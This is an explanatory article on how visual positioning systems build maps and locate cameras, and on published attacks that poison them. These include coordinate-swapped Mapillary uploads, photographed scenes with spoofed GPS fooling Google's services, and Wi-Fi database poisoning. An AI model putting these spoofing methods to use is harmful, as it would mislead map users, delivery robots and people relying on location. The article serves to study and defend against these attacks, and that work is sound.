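# Data poisoning and spoofed scans in visual positioning systems, and how to detect them

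## How a visual positioning system builds its map and locates a camera

A visual positioning system (VPS) estimates a device's position and orientation by matching its camera images to a stored map. This estimate, called a pose, consists of three numbers for where the camera is and three for which way it faces. Augmented-reality apps use poses to fix virtual objects to real streets, and delivery robots have begun to use them to find the right kerb.

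GPS does a similar job, but it is often too coarse in a city. Its error is 3 to 5 metres in favourable conditions, according to *Mapping the World For Machines with Scaniverse* by Niantic Spatial, a mapping company that split off from the original maker of the game Pokémon Go. In *Pokémon Go's AR data has been turned into centimeter-accurate navigation*, Jacobs describes estimates drifting by tens of metres where signals bounce off glass and concrete. Companies report smaller errors for their own visual systems in places their maps cover. Google describes its system as often accurate to less than a metre and less than a degree, and Niantic Spatial advertises accuracy to centimetres in places scanned beforehand.

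Such maps need a huge number of photographs, and the public is a cheap source of them. A scan is a set of images or a short video of a place, uploaded with location and motion-sensor data to build or update a map. Data poisoning means submitting false or manipulated data to make the map wrong. One way to do this is to submit a spoofed scan, in which the uploader misrepresents where or when it was taken, or what it shows. The harm such data can do depends on parts of the system that its designers built mainly to handle honest mistakes.

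### From a phone to a map

When someone walks around a fountain for half a minute, filming it with a phone, the upload holds more than video. According to Jacobs, each image from Niantic's games came with data including latitude and longitude, camera orientation and motion data. Mapillary, a street-photo service that Meta owns, needs less. *That Doesn't Go There* (Slocum, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on shared augmented-reality maps, gives Mapillary's minimum as three images, each with a latitude, longitude, altitude and time.

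Software on the server first looks for features, which are small patches of an image that it can find again from another angle. The corner of a window or a letter on a sign is suitable, unlike a stretch of blank wall. For each feature, the software computes a descriptor, a list of numbers summarising the patch that should change little when the camera moves or the light shifts. Google uses neural networks to pick out the parts of its street photographs that are likely to stay recognisable for a long time, presumably stonework rather than parked cars.

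Next, the software matches descriptors across overlapping images by pairing the closest ones. Some pairs are wrong because different windows can look alike, so a geometric check removes pairs that don't fit a single camera movement between the images.

Structure from motion (SfM) then recovers the camera poses and the 3D points together. From the matches between two images it works out how the second camera stood relative to the first. Once it has that, the two lines of sight to the same window corner cross at a point in space, and the corner gets a 3D position. A third image that shows some of those corners gets its own pose from them and contributes new points, and so on through the video. Small errors pile up along the way, so the software finishes (and usually pauses at intervals) with a correction called bundle adjustment. It shifts all the poses and all the points at once to make this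 sum as small as possible:

E = Σ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(RᵢXⱼ + tᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢⱼ is the pixel at which image i shows point j, and Xⱼ is the current estimate of that point's position in space. The rotation Rᵢ and the shift tᵢ convert map coordinates into the coordinates of camera i, and π projects the result onto the image. The reprojection error is the distance between this projected point and xᵢⱼ. The sum runs over every sighting of every point. Each term usually passes through a function that limits the influence of very large errors, so that one bad match cannot move a camera's estimated position far from the correct one.

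A rough calculation shows why centimetre accuracy is possible. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a wall 10 metres away, moving the camera one centimetre sideways shifts the image of the wall by 1,000 × 0.01 / 10 = 1 pixel. Software can locate a sharp corner to within about one pixel, and it can average over hundreds of corners.

Moving the whole reconstruction a kilometre east, rotating it, or doubling its size along with the distances between the cameras leaves the reprojection error E unchanged. Images alone therefore determine the shape of a place, but not its size or where it is on Earth. The system gets those from GPS tags and motion readings, or by matching the images to a part of the map whose position the operator already trusts. Since a low reprojection error is evidence only that the images agree with one another, a flawless video of one square can have a tiny error even when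 it is uploaded with the coordinates of another.

In the classic design, the server stores a cloud of 3D points, each with a position and a descriptor, and often a compact summary of each source image. Google's point cloud has trillions of points, computed from tens of billions of street photographs. Scaniverse, Niantic Spatial's app and website for capturing places, merges scans made by several people at different times and on different devices into one model, which it updates as new scans come in. Through this merging, one contributor's error or deliberately false scan can become part of a map that other people use.

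### From a photograph to a pose

Some weeks later, a visitor by the fountain opens an app. The phone sends the server an image, or only the features it has extracted from the image. *Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines for Privacy-Preserving Image Queries* (Kim, Moon and Hong, 2026) explains that the phone therefore doesn't need to store a huge map or do the heavy computing. But anyone who intercepts the query may be able to rebuild the picture, even from the features alone.

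Comparing one photograph with trillions of points would be impractical, so the server first narrows the search. Place recognition finds the stored image or area that most resembles the current view, typically by comparing a summary of the whole photograph with stored summaries. A GPS reading can also do much of this narrowing. Niantic's *VPS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, which describes an earlier version of its service, says the server takes a query image and a GPS location, then tries the maps that exist at that location. Tory Smith, a product director at Niantic Spatial, said in the company's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026) that these systems have historically needed a prior estimate of location, usually from GPS. Although the companies sell visual positioning as the remedy for bad GPS, a badly wrong GPS reading can send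 the search to the wrong part of the map, where a genuine photograph will most likely match nothing.

With the area settled, the server compares the descriptors in the photograph with those of the map points nearby. Each match links a pixel to a point in space (hence "2D-3D matching"), and three good matches are enough to fix the pose. Picture lines running from the camera to three map points. The calibrated image gives the angle θ between any two of the lines, and the map gives the distance D between the two points at their far ends. If the unknown distances from the camera to those points are a and b, the law of cosines requires

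D² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

Three points make three such pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown distances. The distances then determine the camera's position and orientation. The equations can have up to four valid solutions, so the system uses a further match to pick the right one.

### How RANSAC chooses among matches

In a busy street, half of the matches may be wrong, and a single wrong match among the three used to compute a pose usually ruins it. RANSAC (random sample consensus) therefore tries many random samples of three matches. For each sample, it computes a pose, projects the other map points into the photograph from that pose, and counts the inliers, which are the matches whose map point lands within a few pixels of its matched image point. It then takes the pose with the most inliers and refines it by minimizing the same reprojection error as before over all of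 those inliers, this time with the map points held fixed.

How many rounds are enough? Let w be the share of matches that are correct and s the number in each sample. A sample is entirely correct with probability about wˢ, so N samples in a row all contain an error with probability (1 − wˢ)ᴺ. To get at least one clean sample with probability p, the algorithm needs

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − wˢ)

With s = 3 and p = 0.99, if half the matches are correct, w³ is 0.125 and the formula gives 34.5, which rounds up to 35 trials. If only a fifth are correct, w³ falls to 0.008 and the number rises to 574, still a modest load for a computer. Larger samples also require more trials. Kim and colleagues propose a privacy scheme that hides each image point somewhere along a line. Each match then provides one equation instead of two, so computing a pose takes six matches instead of three. If half the matches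 are correct, that requires 293 trials.

RANSAC is very good at finding the true pose when false matches are scattered, which is the case it was designed for. Suppose a photograph yields 100 matches, of which 40 are correct and 60 are false, and each false match points to a different pose. Any sample that includes a false match then produces a pose with hardly any support beyond the sample itself, while the true pose gets 40 inliers. About 70 trials are enough to find the true pose, even though most of the matches are wrong.

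If the 60 false matches all agree on one other pose, that pose gets 60 inliers to the true pose's 40, and RANSAC returns it. Running more trials does not help, because the false pose would still have the most inliers even if RANSAC tested every possible set of three matches. A confidence score computed from the inlier count would also be higher than for the true pose. An attacker needs only 41 of the 100 matches to agree on a false pose, and fewer when darkness or scaffolding reduces the number of correct matches below 40. A more careful system could detect that a second large group of matches supports a different pose and return no pose, but plain RANSAC keeps only the pose with the most inliers.

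Sixty independent errors are very unlikely to agree by accident, but errors with a common source can agree. Two identical façades on a street can cause this without an attacker. A large photograph of another place in front of the camera can also cause it, as can a false scan that has shifted a stretch of the map by 20 metres, because all the points in that stretch moved together.

### Maps in neural networks, splats and large models

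Scene coordinate regression stores the map in a neural network's weights instead of a list of points, so no one can inspect it point by point. Engineers train the network on scans of one place until it can take a patch of a new photograph and output that patch's 3D coordinates directly. The rest of the procedure hardly changes, since these outputs are 2D-3D matches that RANSAC still filters.

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until images rendered from each photograph's camera pose resemble that photograph. Those poses usually come from SfM, so errors in them carry over into the splat. People mostly use splats for viewing (Scaniverse produces them alongside meshes and positioning maps), but software can also refine a pose by comparing a rendered view with the live camera image.

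A large geospatial model learns from many places at once so that it can handle places for which it has little data. Niantic Spatial is building one on more than 30 billion images with known poses. In *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026), the company's technology chief, Brian McClendon, says it treats player data as high-quality training material for making sense of poorer data elsewhere. A false scan added to a point cloud can damage the map of the place it is supposed to show. If the same scan is used to train a shared model, it could in principle affect other places too, although a few bad scans among billions of images would normally have very little effect.

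### Who runs these systems and who relies on them

Google's service is the longest-running of the large ones covered here. The same technology has powered Live View, the walking directions in Google Maps that draw arrows over the camera image, since 2019, according to Google's *Make the world your canvas with the ARCore Geospatial API*. The Geospatial API makes the technology available to outside developers, and in 2026 the API reached headsets and glasses as a preview. *Building a Mixed-Reality Tour Guide with Android XR* (Fatus, Hetzroni and Mehrnoosh, 2026) describes a demonstration app that waits until the reported accuracy of position and heading meets a threshold and otherwise prompts the user to go outdoors and look around. This is sensible design, but it relies on the service's own estimate of its error.

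Niantic sold Pokémon Go and other games to Scopely for $3.5 billion in 2025 and spun off its mapping business as Niantic Spatial (Kawale, 2026, *How Pokemon Go's maker is building geospatial models to guide robots*). A public dispute arose in June 2026 over whether players' scans had reached a drone company; Niantic Spatial denied that they had (Shepard, 2026, *Pokémon Go Data Wasn’t Shared With Drone Company, Niantic Spatial Says*). The company's current product, VPS 2.0, dates from April 2026 and has two modes (Hayden, 2026, *Ground Truth*). In places that somebody has scanned, it returns a full six-number pose to near-centimetre precision. Everywhere else it returns only position and heading, correcting GPS with ordinary maps, terrain models, existing scans and the device's own sensors. A device switches between the modes automatically. An attack on a scanned map therefore mainly affects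 the precise mode, while the broad mode relies on more sources, each of them coarser.

The company's first robotics customer is Coco Robotics, which runs roughly 1,000 delivery robots in cities including Los Angeles, Miami and Helsinki. Niantic Spatial (2026) announced the partnership in March. Jacobs reports that each robot has four cameras at about hip height and can combine the visual estimate with GPS. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Gioino that the work was at a very early stage, so Coco's millions of miles of deliveries provide little evidence of how its robots behave when visual positioning goes wrong. The harm Rash had in mind was a robot waiting for an order in the wrong place, which is mostly a nuisance when the robot travels at about five miles per hour.

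Defence customers have more to lose. Vantor (2025), which sells 3D terrain models made from satellite imagery, announced a joint system with Niantic Spatial in December 2025. Vantor's Raptor software locates drones by aligning their video with the terrain model, Niantic Spatial's VPS locates people and vehicles on the ground, and both report positions in one coordinate system. The companies designed it for places where GPS is jammed or unavailable, so users lose one of the easier ways to check a visual estimate. Smith said in March 2026 that early tests had reduced the error to roughly 1.5 metres in many scenarios, and listed dense tree canopy, deserts, open ocean and building interiors without reference images as hard cases.

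### Open and curated maps

An open map accepts contributions from any user, while a curated map accepts them only from trusted people or vehicles. Slocum and colleagues call open maps "non-curated" and use Mapillary as their example. Mapillary has more than 3 billion images and accepts them from anyone, whether taken with phones, dashcams or professional rigs. Since June 2026, users of the mapping software ArcGIS have been able to open these images in it (Shi and Windahl, 2026, *Introducing Mapillary Global Street-level Imagery (beta)*). Mapillary builds 3D reconstructions from the images, but it had no public interface for augmented reality when Slocum and colleagues studied it, so they built a simple viewer on its open-source SfM library. Results about false uploads to Mapillary therefore concern a working open map, but Slocum and colleagues used their own software to show how such a map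 would mislead a positioning service.

Google's map is their example of a curated one, because company cars gather the street photographs, but the label fits only loosely. Street View's roughly 280 billion images come partly from users' uploads and partly from Google's own collection, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Kamerás, mindent látó autók lepik el a magyar utakat* (2026). Google says the VPS map is built from Street View but doesn't say whether it includes users' images. Niantic Spatial doesn't fit either label well. Its first VPS grew out of scans that players chose to submit, each of a particular public landmark. Its model now learns increasingly from data generated by business customers, who are a smaller and more accountable group than the players of a free game.

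A map open to public uploads has wider coverage and fresher images, since a million volunteers will photograph the site of a demolished building sooner than a mapping car that passes once a year. Curating the map gives its operator control only over uploads. Slocum and colleagues did not try to poison Google's map, because ordinary users cannot write to it, but they could still get the live service to place them where they were not standing.

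The table pairs an attacker's possible goals with the places where the attacker can interfere. A wrong position is generally worse for a robot than no position, because a robot that detects that it is lost can stop or fall back on GPS.

| Point of entry | Wrong position | No position | Stolen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | A false scan shifts part of the map or adds a place that does not exist | Bad images make the reconstruction fail or leave holes in it | Little to gain directly |
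| Surroundings | Added or altered landmarks create matches that agree on a false pose | Covered or removed landmarks leave too few inliers | Little to gain directly |
| Query | A picture of another place, with a matching GPS reading, yields a pose there | A false GPS reading sends the search to the wrong map | An intercepted query can reveal the user's image; a forged one can fetch content meant for people on the spot |
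| Model files | Changed points or weights move the estimate, always or only when a chosen trigger is in view (a backdoor) | Corrupted files stop localization altogether | A copied map can reveal the places that people scanned |

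## Fake scans and false location data sent to shared maps

In August 2024, Slocum and colleagues presented attacks on three services for sharing augmented reality: Meta's Mapillary, and Google's Cloud Anchors and Geospatial API. Their attacker was an ordinary user with an unmodified app and no special permissions. The researchers knew of no earlier documented attacks of this kind on these services. Their results describe the services as they were at the time.

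The study distinguishes writing to a shared map from reading it. A user writes by sending images that become part of the map, or by attaching a hologram, a virtual object that later visitors see at that spot through a phone or headset. A user reads by sending camera images to learn their own pose and fetch nearby holograms. A false write can mislead everyone who comes afterwards, while a false read misleads no other user but can give the attacker, for example, a note left for colleagues in a private office.

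### Swapped coordinates on Mapillary

To test Mapillary, the researchers photographed two outdoor places and swapped the location data between the two sets of images, so that each place would appear on the map at the other's coordinates. They repeated this eight times, with 15 image sequences in all (one was a duplicate rather than half of a swap). Mapillary processed all 15 and displayed them in the wrong places. The sequences covered streets and open grass at various times of day, so the result doesn't depend on a single scene.

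Mapillary accepted these uploads because it did not check whether the pictures were taken at the coordinates attached to them. It screened for basic undesirable content and rejected future dates. The swap also left the reprojection error unchanged, and the false coordinates formed a believable track because they came from a real walk somewhere else. A test that examines only the upload therefore has very little evidence of the error. Detecting it requires outside data, such as an older photograph of the same corner.

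Mapillary had permitted the tests and set aside a geofenced area where only test accounts could see the uploads. This protected the public, but it also meant the tests did not show how the false sequences would have merged with other people's genuine pictures of the same streets.

The researchers also used their own viewer to test what a later visitor would see. They took five images each of a grass field and a place with pipes, plus one more of each to serve as the visitor's view. The field's hologram was a "dig safe" sign, and the hologram for the pipes warned of an underground gas line. After the swap, the viewer showed "dig safe" for the visitor's image of the pipes.

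That was a laboratory simulation with one pair of scenes, and the viewer did not use the visitor's GPS, which a commercial service would often use to narrow the search. Suppose the field and the pipes are 800 metres apart. When a visitor at the pipes sends a GPS reading, the service searches the map there, finds only pictures of grass, and most likely returns no pose. If an attacker has instead shifted a scan of the pipes by 30 metres, the search has to include the shifted scan, because the visitor's GPS could easily be off by that much. The images match, and the service returns a pose with plenty of inliers that is 30 metres wrong. If this reasoning is right, small shifts are more dangerous than large ones to a service that uses GPS, and people looking at the map are less likely to notice them. Slocum and colleagues did not test small shifts.

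Their other attack on Mapillary changed the images but not their coordinates. Mapillary runs object detection on uploaded images and adds the traffic signs, hydrants and lamp posts it detects to the map. The researchers used Photoshop to insert a stop sign into an image sequence of an empty street, and Mapillary added the sign to its map.

The software did reject versions in which the sign didn't look photographic or was the wrong size for its distance, and it needed the sign in at least three images to place it accurately. Requiring several images is a sensible geometric test, because lines of sight from different camera positions should cross at the real object. But the same uploader supplied every image and could make the lines cross anywhere. Requiring a sighting from a second, unrelated contributor would have made the forgery much harder.

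A false stop sign could mislead a navigation app that takes its signs from the map, though it wouldn't shift anyone's pose. It may also be hard to remove. In *How to correct misplaced objects/features in the map?*, a thread on Mapillary's forum, a staff member said they had no way to correct features by hand. They could delete images or wait for new ones, after which the software would recompute the position.

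### A photograph on a monitor and Google's Cloud Anchors

Google's Cloud Anchors lets several people see the same hologram in the same place. One user films the spot from several angles, and Google's servers build a small map from the images. Another user's phone then finds its pose in that map. The service uses camera images and motion readings but no GPS, so it is a kind of VPS for one room or garden. Anyone in the session can write to the map. Joining a session requires a numeric room code, but the codes were sequential by default, so they were easy to guess.

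Slocum and colleagues pointed a phone at a monitor showing a photograph of the place. They used six scenes and made 16 attempts for each combination of attack and condition. In the cluttered condition, the photograph and the real place differed by some added or altered objects. Each table cell gives the number of successes out of 16, first for the unchanged scene and then for the cluttered one.

| Scene | Reading | Writing | Writing with added trigger objects |
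|---|---|---|---|
| Office desk | 13 / 10 | 8 / 7 | 15 / 15 |
| Bedroom desk | 12 / 7 | 6 / 4 | 13 / 12 |
| Bedroom bed | 14 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 13 |
| Garden | 5 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Barbecue area | 16 / 15 | 16 / 15 | 16 / 16 |
| Pool | 16 / 15 | 15 / 14 | 16 / 16 |

In the unchanged scenes, read attacks worked in 76 of 96 trials (79%) and write attacks in 56 (58%). Clutter reduced these to 56 and 48. Reading was easier because a genuine user had already filmed the real place from many angles, and the attacker needed to match only part of that map. To write, the attacker had to supply those angles from a single flat picture.

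Nearly every attempt to write failed in the garden, apparently because it had few of the flat surfaces that the service relies on to build a map. Honest users had the same trouble there, so this result is little reassurance. The attack's success also fell by roughly 15 to 25% when the real place was much darker than the photograph.

For the trigger test, the researchers put a marked sheet of paper and a spinner beside the monitor while writing, and later placed the same objects in the real scene. With the objects present, writing succeeded in 78 of 96 trials in the unchanged scenes and 73 of 96 in the cluttered ones. The study reports a success rate of over 90% with triggers, which matches these counts only if the garden is excluded. The objects worked poorly as a trigger, because the hologram still appeared about half the time without them. The objects alone never made it appear in a different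 place. They seem to have worked mainly as extra landmarks shared by the false map and the real scene, which made a match easier.

### Why a flat picture passed

Given only one image, feature-matching software has little chance of telling a building from a good photograph of it. RANSAC doesn't help, because the matches are all consistent with one another.

Moving the phone should reveal that its camera is filming a monitor rather than a real scene. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the phone 10 centimetres sideways shifts a real wall 10 metres away by 10 pixels in the image and a real bench 2.5 metres away by 40. If the wall and bench are shown on a monitor half a metre away, both shift by about 200 pixels. The phone's motion sensors measure the 10 centimetres, so in principle the phone has enough data to calculate that the whole scene lies on one flat surface within arm's reach.

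Google doesn't publish the details of its matching, so we can only infer which comparisons it made from what got through. Phone orientation mattered, since a read could fail if one person had held the phone upright and the other sideways. Depth evidently didn't matter enough to stop the attack. Slocum and colleagues think the services treat the flaws in a fake as noise, because honest users also send in blurred pictures and rooms where someone has moved the chairs. They suspect the companies wanted to make it easy to take part while shared augmented reality was new. A depth camera can expose the flat screen, and they built a prototype defence on that idea.

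### Reading from Google's global map

Slocum and colleagues tested only reading from the map behind the Geospatial API, because that map is curated. They placed 23 holograms around a university campus and photographed each spot. They then displayed the photographs on a monitor in front of a second phone, while an app on that phone supplied the matching false GPS position.

The attack succeeded at every location when the phone was half a metre from the monitor. Success meant getting the hologram in fewer than three tries. The camera had trouble focusing at shorter distances, and the success rate dropped steeply at longer ones as the photograph looked smaller and the surrounding room came into view. Honest users standing in the real places succeeded every time.

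This result is the study's most directly relevant to large positioning services because it came from Google's live system. The system could compare the picture with the GPS reading, which would catch an accidental fault in either one, but here the attacker had set both. An operator therefore can't treat a successful position fix as proof that a contributor was at that location.

The immediate danger to a delivery robot is smaller. The attacker fooled the service about the location of their own phone, and to do the same to someone else's robot they would have to gain access to its cameras or put something in front of them. The attack would first harm people who use location to control access, such as the organisers of a city-wide treasure hunt.

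### What the companies have changed since 2024

Slocum and colleagues reported their findings to Google and Meta. Both of Google's services are part of its ARCore toolkit. Google lists no measure against photographed scenes or emulated GPS in its summary of changes to the toolkit from version 1.31, which introduced the Geospatial API, to version 1.54. But the matching runs on Google's servers, where the company could add a check without telling developers, so it is unknown whether the attacks would still work.

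Mapillary's changes are easier to see because some of its checks run in an upload tool with public source code. Version 0.14.6, which Mapillary had released by February 2026, blocks "zigzag" sequences. Mapillary doesn't define the term in its announcement, but it presumably means tracks that jump back and forth. The same version reduced the "sequence cutoff distance" to 100 metres, so the tool probably splits a sequence at any larger gap.

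The tool also has a speed limit of about 111 metres per second, or 400 kilometres an hour. Because of this limit, it rejected all 4,490 images from a contributor's time-lapse video of a freeway drive in July 2025, according to the forum thread *Mapillary_Tools "Mapillary Capture Speed Too Fast Error" when capturing at freeway speeds*. Version 0.14.6 includes a fix for speed-limit problems with time-lapse video.

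These checks test whether a person or vehicle could have travelled the track. They should catch a failing GPS receiver and a careless forger who makes up coordinates. The swapped sequences of 2024 would probably pass, because their coordinates came from real walks. The checks run on the contributor's own computer, where an attacker can change them, so they protect the map only if the server repeats them.

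Mapillary has also added a score from 0 to 1 for the visual quality of each image and sequence, as *Feedback wanted* describes. The score is meant to help people find dark or blurry pictures, so a sharp photograph with false coordinates should score well. Mapillary still requires only a latitude, a longitude and a time as image metadata, and anyone can edit these.

### Replays, virtual cameras and rendered scans

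A photograph on a monitor is a crude fake because it is flat, has a border, and forces the camera to be at the right distance to focus. Other kinds of spoofed scan lack some of these flaws. Slocum and colleagues did not test them, so the discussion below is inferred from how the systems work.

An old scan resubmitted with a false, recent date is the hardest fake scan to notice. Its images show the right place with accurate depth, and its motion readings match the images because both come from the same visit. The replay does no harm if the street hasn't changed, but it could put a demolished building back on the map.

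A virtual camera is software that supplies an app with a video file as though it came from the phone's lens. The forger no longer has to film a monitor, which avoids its glare and border, but a video of a flat photograph still shows a flat surface. The forger also has to make the motion readings match the movement in the video. Slocum and colleagues mention that sound waves can disturb motion sensors, but they did not test this.

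Someone with a detailed 3D model of a square can render what a camera would see on a walk through it. Near objects in the rendered images shift more than distant ones, as they do in real footage, so the test that detects a flat picture would not detect these images. An attacker could also edit the model to add a doorway that doesn't exist in the real square.

Making a video with an AI generator doesn't require a model of a real place, but the video's geometry has to be consistent for SfM to reconstruct it. Each window corner has to stay at one point in space from frame to frame, or its matches will not fit a single set of camera poses. If the generator let the corners drift, the reconstruction would fail instead of producing a convincing false street. The 2024 success rates came from flat pictures and edited photographs, so separate tests are needed to find out how many generated videos would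 pass on a deployed service.

### Why people would send false scans

The best-documented motive for submitting fake scans is a trivial one, earning rewards in a game. Pokémon Go gave players items for scanning landmarks, including Poffins, a treat for their Pokémon. According to *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, an article on the fan news site Pokémon GO Hub, Niantic had to ban players from holding the phone down and scanning the ground. A video of the pavement submitted as a scan of a statue is a spoofed scan because it misstates what it shows, even though the player presumably just wanted a Poffin and did not mean to damage the map. Most such scans would do little damage, because bare ground has few distinctive features and would rarely match anything.

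Paying people for images would strengthen the same temptation. A contributor who earns money per street has a reason to submit one drive twice under different dates, or to invent a drive. They also have a reason to make the fake convincing, while the player scanning the pavement had no need to if the game gave out the reward anyway.

Sabotage is harder, since the false data has to survive processing and reach a particular victim. Slocum and colleagues give the most detail on the example of the misplaced "dig safe" sign. They also describe someone leaving obscene or extremist holograms in a kindergarten or at a holy site without going there. They warn that false data may spread, since companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft contribute to the shared maps of the Overture Maps Foundation.

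Privacy could also be a motive, since a resident might prefer a useless map of their courtyard to an accurate one. Mapping companies do receive privacy complaints, and complaining to moderators is much easier than poisoning a map. In a Mapillary forum thread, for example, one user asked the moderators whether to report pictures that someone had taken discreetly inside buildings.

Protest became a more plausible motive for submitting false data in June 2026, when the Dutch newspaper Trouw linked Pokémon Go scans to military drones. The link was Niantic Spatial's partnership with Vantor, whose customers include armed forces. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* quotes Trouw's summary of the grievance: "First you think you are playing a game", and then your data can be used in a war.

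Niantic Spatial's denial was narrower than some headlines suggested. The company told Kotaku that its agreement with Vantor, still at a very early stage, did not include sharing the scans. It also said that its models were trained on the scans but did not give access to the scans themselves. Taylor (2026) reported in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that both companies denied Vantor had received the scans, but that the scans had helped train Niantic's models.

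The argument is about whether the obligations attached to data also apply to a model trained on it. Pokémon GO Hub thinks it would be foolish to assume that a paying customer doesn't use the technology, but accepts that nobody has confirmed a military use. Vantor also has a US Army contract worth up to $217 million for 3D terrain data, though The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* notes that no public evidence links the scans to that contract.

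An angry player who wanted to protest with false scans would have needed to submit them outside Pokémon Go, such as through Scaniverse. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that scanning in the game, and the sharing of its data with the company, had ended as part of the game's move to Scopely. Pokémon GO Hub believed the game was still sharing data, based on an interview given after the sale, but the company's statement is more direct and probably more recent. None of these accounts mentions anyone trying to submit false scans in protest.

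### Wrong data on live maps

Apart from Slocum and colleagues' own tests, neither their paper nor this coverage of the Pokémon Go dispute describes deliberate poisoning of a deployed VPS. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since none of these writers set out to look for cases. A successful false scan might also be mistaken for an ordinary mapping error or go unnoticed.

Ordinary errors do reach the public map. In the thread *Cleaning up Mapillary Coverage*, Said, a Mapillary employee, asked users to list sequences with wrong coordinates so that the company could delete them. The replies included pictures taken on land that the map showed at sea, and others taken on a road but placed beside it. One user had found their own misplaced uploads and asked for help removing them. Nothing in the thread points to malice, but such errors on the live map suggest that the geofenced test area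 was not unusually lax.

Misplaced images were removed only when someone noticed them and staff found the time. In *Moderation backlog*, joostjakob described several badly misplaced sequences in Ghent, Belgium, that were reported on 16 February but stayed up long enough to prompt a complaint. A mistake in the contributor's own processing probably caused the error. Users could not contact the contributor, and they could report single images but not a whole sequence. After the complaint appeared on the forum, a staff member promised to remove the images within 24 hours.

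## What attacks on Wi-Fi and traffic maps show

The Mapillary tests did not settle what happens when false data competes with genuine reports of the same place. Researchers have measured this on two other kinds of live service that also depend on data from the public, Wi-Fi positioning and traffic maps.

Wi-Fi positioning can locate a phone with a weak GPS signal or a laptop with no GPS. Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts an identifier. The device sends the identifiers it detects to a provider, whose database holds coordinates for each one. The device's position is calculated from those coordinates. Much of the database comes from phones that report their GPS position along with the access points they detect there.

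### Skyhook and the first false entries

Research on poisoning these databases goes back to a 2009 attack on Skyhook, which supplied positions to Apple's iPhone and iPod touch. Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues surrounded an iPod on a university campus with imitations of access points from the city centre, about 1 km away, and the iPod showed a city-centre position (*iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing*, 2012). The iPod was connected to the internet through another access point that Skyhook had never recorded, and Skyhook added it to its database at the false position. Skyhook used position requests to update its database, so a spoofed request could corrupt it. A VPS that added users' query images to its map could have the same weakness.

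The researchers then kept a second access point with the same identifier running on the campus. After several days of position queries from users there, Skyhook moved the entry to the campus. The move was easy because no real access point in the city centre was generating reports that supported the old location. Tippenhauer and colleagues expected such a move to succeed only where the new location produced far more reports than the old one.

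Unlike the iPod, the iPhone checked its Wi-Fi position against a coarse one from the mobile network and ignored the Wi-Fi position if the two were too far apart. A false position in New York therefore failed on a phone in Europe, but a false position about 1 km from the phone succeeded. This supports the earlier reasoning about small shifts in scans, because a coarse check can't catch an error smaller than its own error.

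### How four providers resolved conflicting reports

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *WILD Attack*, tested whether a distant attacker could override honest reports. They studied Google, Apple, the Chinese service A-Map, and WiGLE, a database to which volunteers upload their readings. They broadcast a targeted access point's identifier at a different place, where real phones detected the false signal and reported it with their true GPS coordinates.

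All four providers accepted such reports. Entries for five invented identifiers appeared after 10 to 14 days at Google, about a week at Apple and A-Map, and within half an hour at WiGLE. Entries for five new, real access points took almost exactly as long, so the providers apparently did not distinguish invented access points from real ones.

In the next experiment, the same identifiers were reported from two places at once. When the places were 183 metres apart, Google created entries in 8 days instead of the usual 13 and put them roughly midway between the two. At 392 metres it took 23 days, and each entry was within 20 metres of one place or the other. Google evidently combined reports from places less than about 200 metres apart and treated reports from places farther apart as conflicting.

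Zhu and colleagues tested how each provider chose between conflicting locations by setting the two places 2.5 km apart and varying the number of phones at each, up to ten. Google chose the place with more phones, and moved an existing entry when the majority changed. Apple and A-Map created no entry in over a month, even with ten phones at one place and one at the other. They may assume that an access point seen in two distant places is a mobile hotspot, which is useless as a landmark. At WiGLE, every report moved the entry towards the reported location, and about ten were enough to move it all the way.

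The table shows what these rules meant for entries that already existed when the false reports began.

| Provider | Rule for distant reports | Effect on correct entries | Time needed | Persistence after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The majority wins | Removed or moved | About 11 days | At least 4 weeks |
| Apple | Neither side counts | Removed | 3 days | At least 2 months |
| A-Map | Neither side counts | Removed | 2 days | 2 to 3 weeks |
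| WiGLE | Every report counts | Moved | Under 30 minutes | At least 9 weeks |

These results come from ten access points at each of three sites: a campus with about 65 mobile devices in range, a housing complex with about 24, and a rural recreation centre with about 7. Disrupting most of Google's entries took 11 days, and moving them took longer. At the rural site, eight entries had disappeared by day 11 and only one had moved to the false location. By day 30, nine had moved. Even on the busy campus, nine of the ten were missing or wrong by then. Passers-by at the attacker's chosen location could add to the false reports without knowing it, so an attack on a place with many honest phones could still succeed if the false location was busier.

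Recovery was slow even though the real access points never stopped transmitting. Two weeks after the false reports ended, only two of Google's campus entries and none of its rural entries were correct again. No site had fully recovered after four weeks.

### Wrong positions and missing positions

The case studies show why a moved entry can be worse than a deleted one. In a spot where GPS was accurate to about 115 metres and Wi-Fi to 12, the researchers moved the Google entries by 5 km. The Uber app on an Android phone then suggested a pickup point 5 km away. The signals around the phone were as strong as before, so the false position had a small estimated error and took precedence over GPS. A high inlier count can mislead a VPS in the same way. In a similar test, after Apple had deleted its entries, an iPhone fell back on GPS. It was about 60 metres off but displayed an uncertainty of around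 100 metres, so the user had a warning.

To avoid misleading anyone, Zhu and colleagues attacked only access points they had installed themselves. In the case studies, they switched these on for less than five minutes, when nobody else was around. They did not carry out their most alarming scenario, disabling Wi-Fi positioning across Tallinn. They identified 262,073 access points there and estimated that the hardware for an attack would cost about $5,200. The estimate assumes that no provider would notice so many access points appearing in one place, which seems optimistic.

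They recommend Apple's rule of accepting neither side, because a missing position is easier to notice than a wrong one. But that rule makes entries easy to delete. Apple's entries disappeared in three days at all three sites, regardless of how many honest phones there were. Wang, Wang and colleagues had warned in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), a study of traffic maps, that if a service ignores all inconsistent reports, an attacker can disable it by sending inconsistent data.

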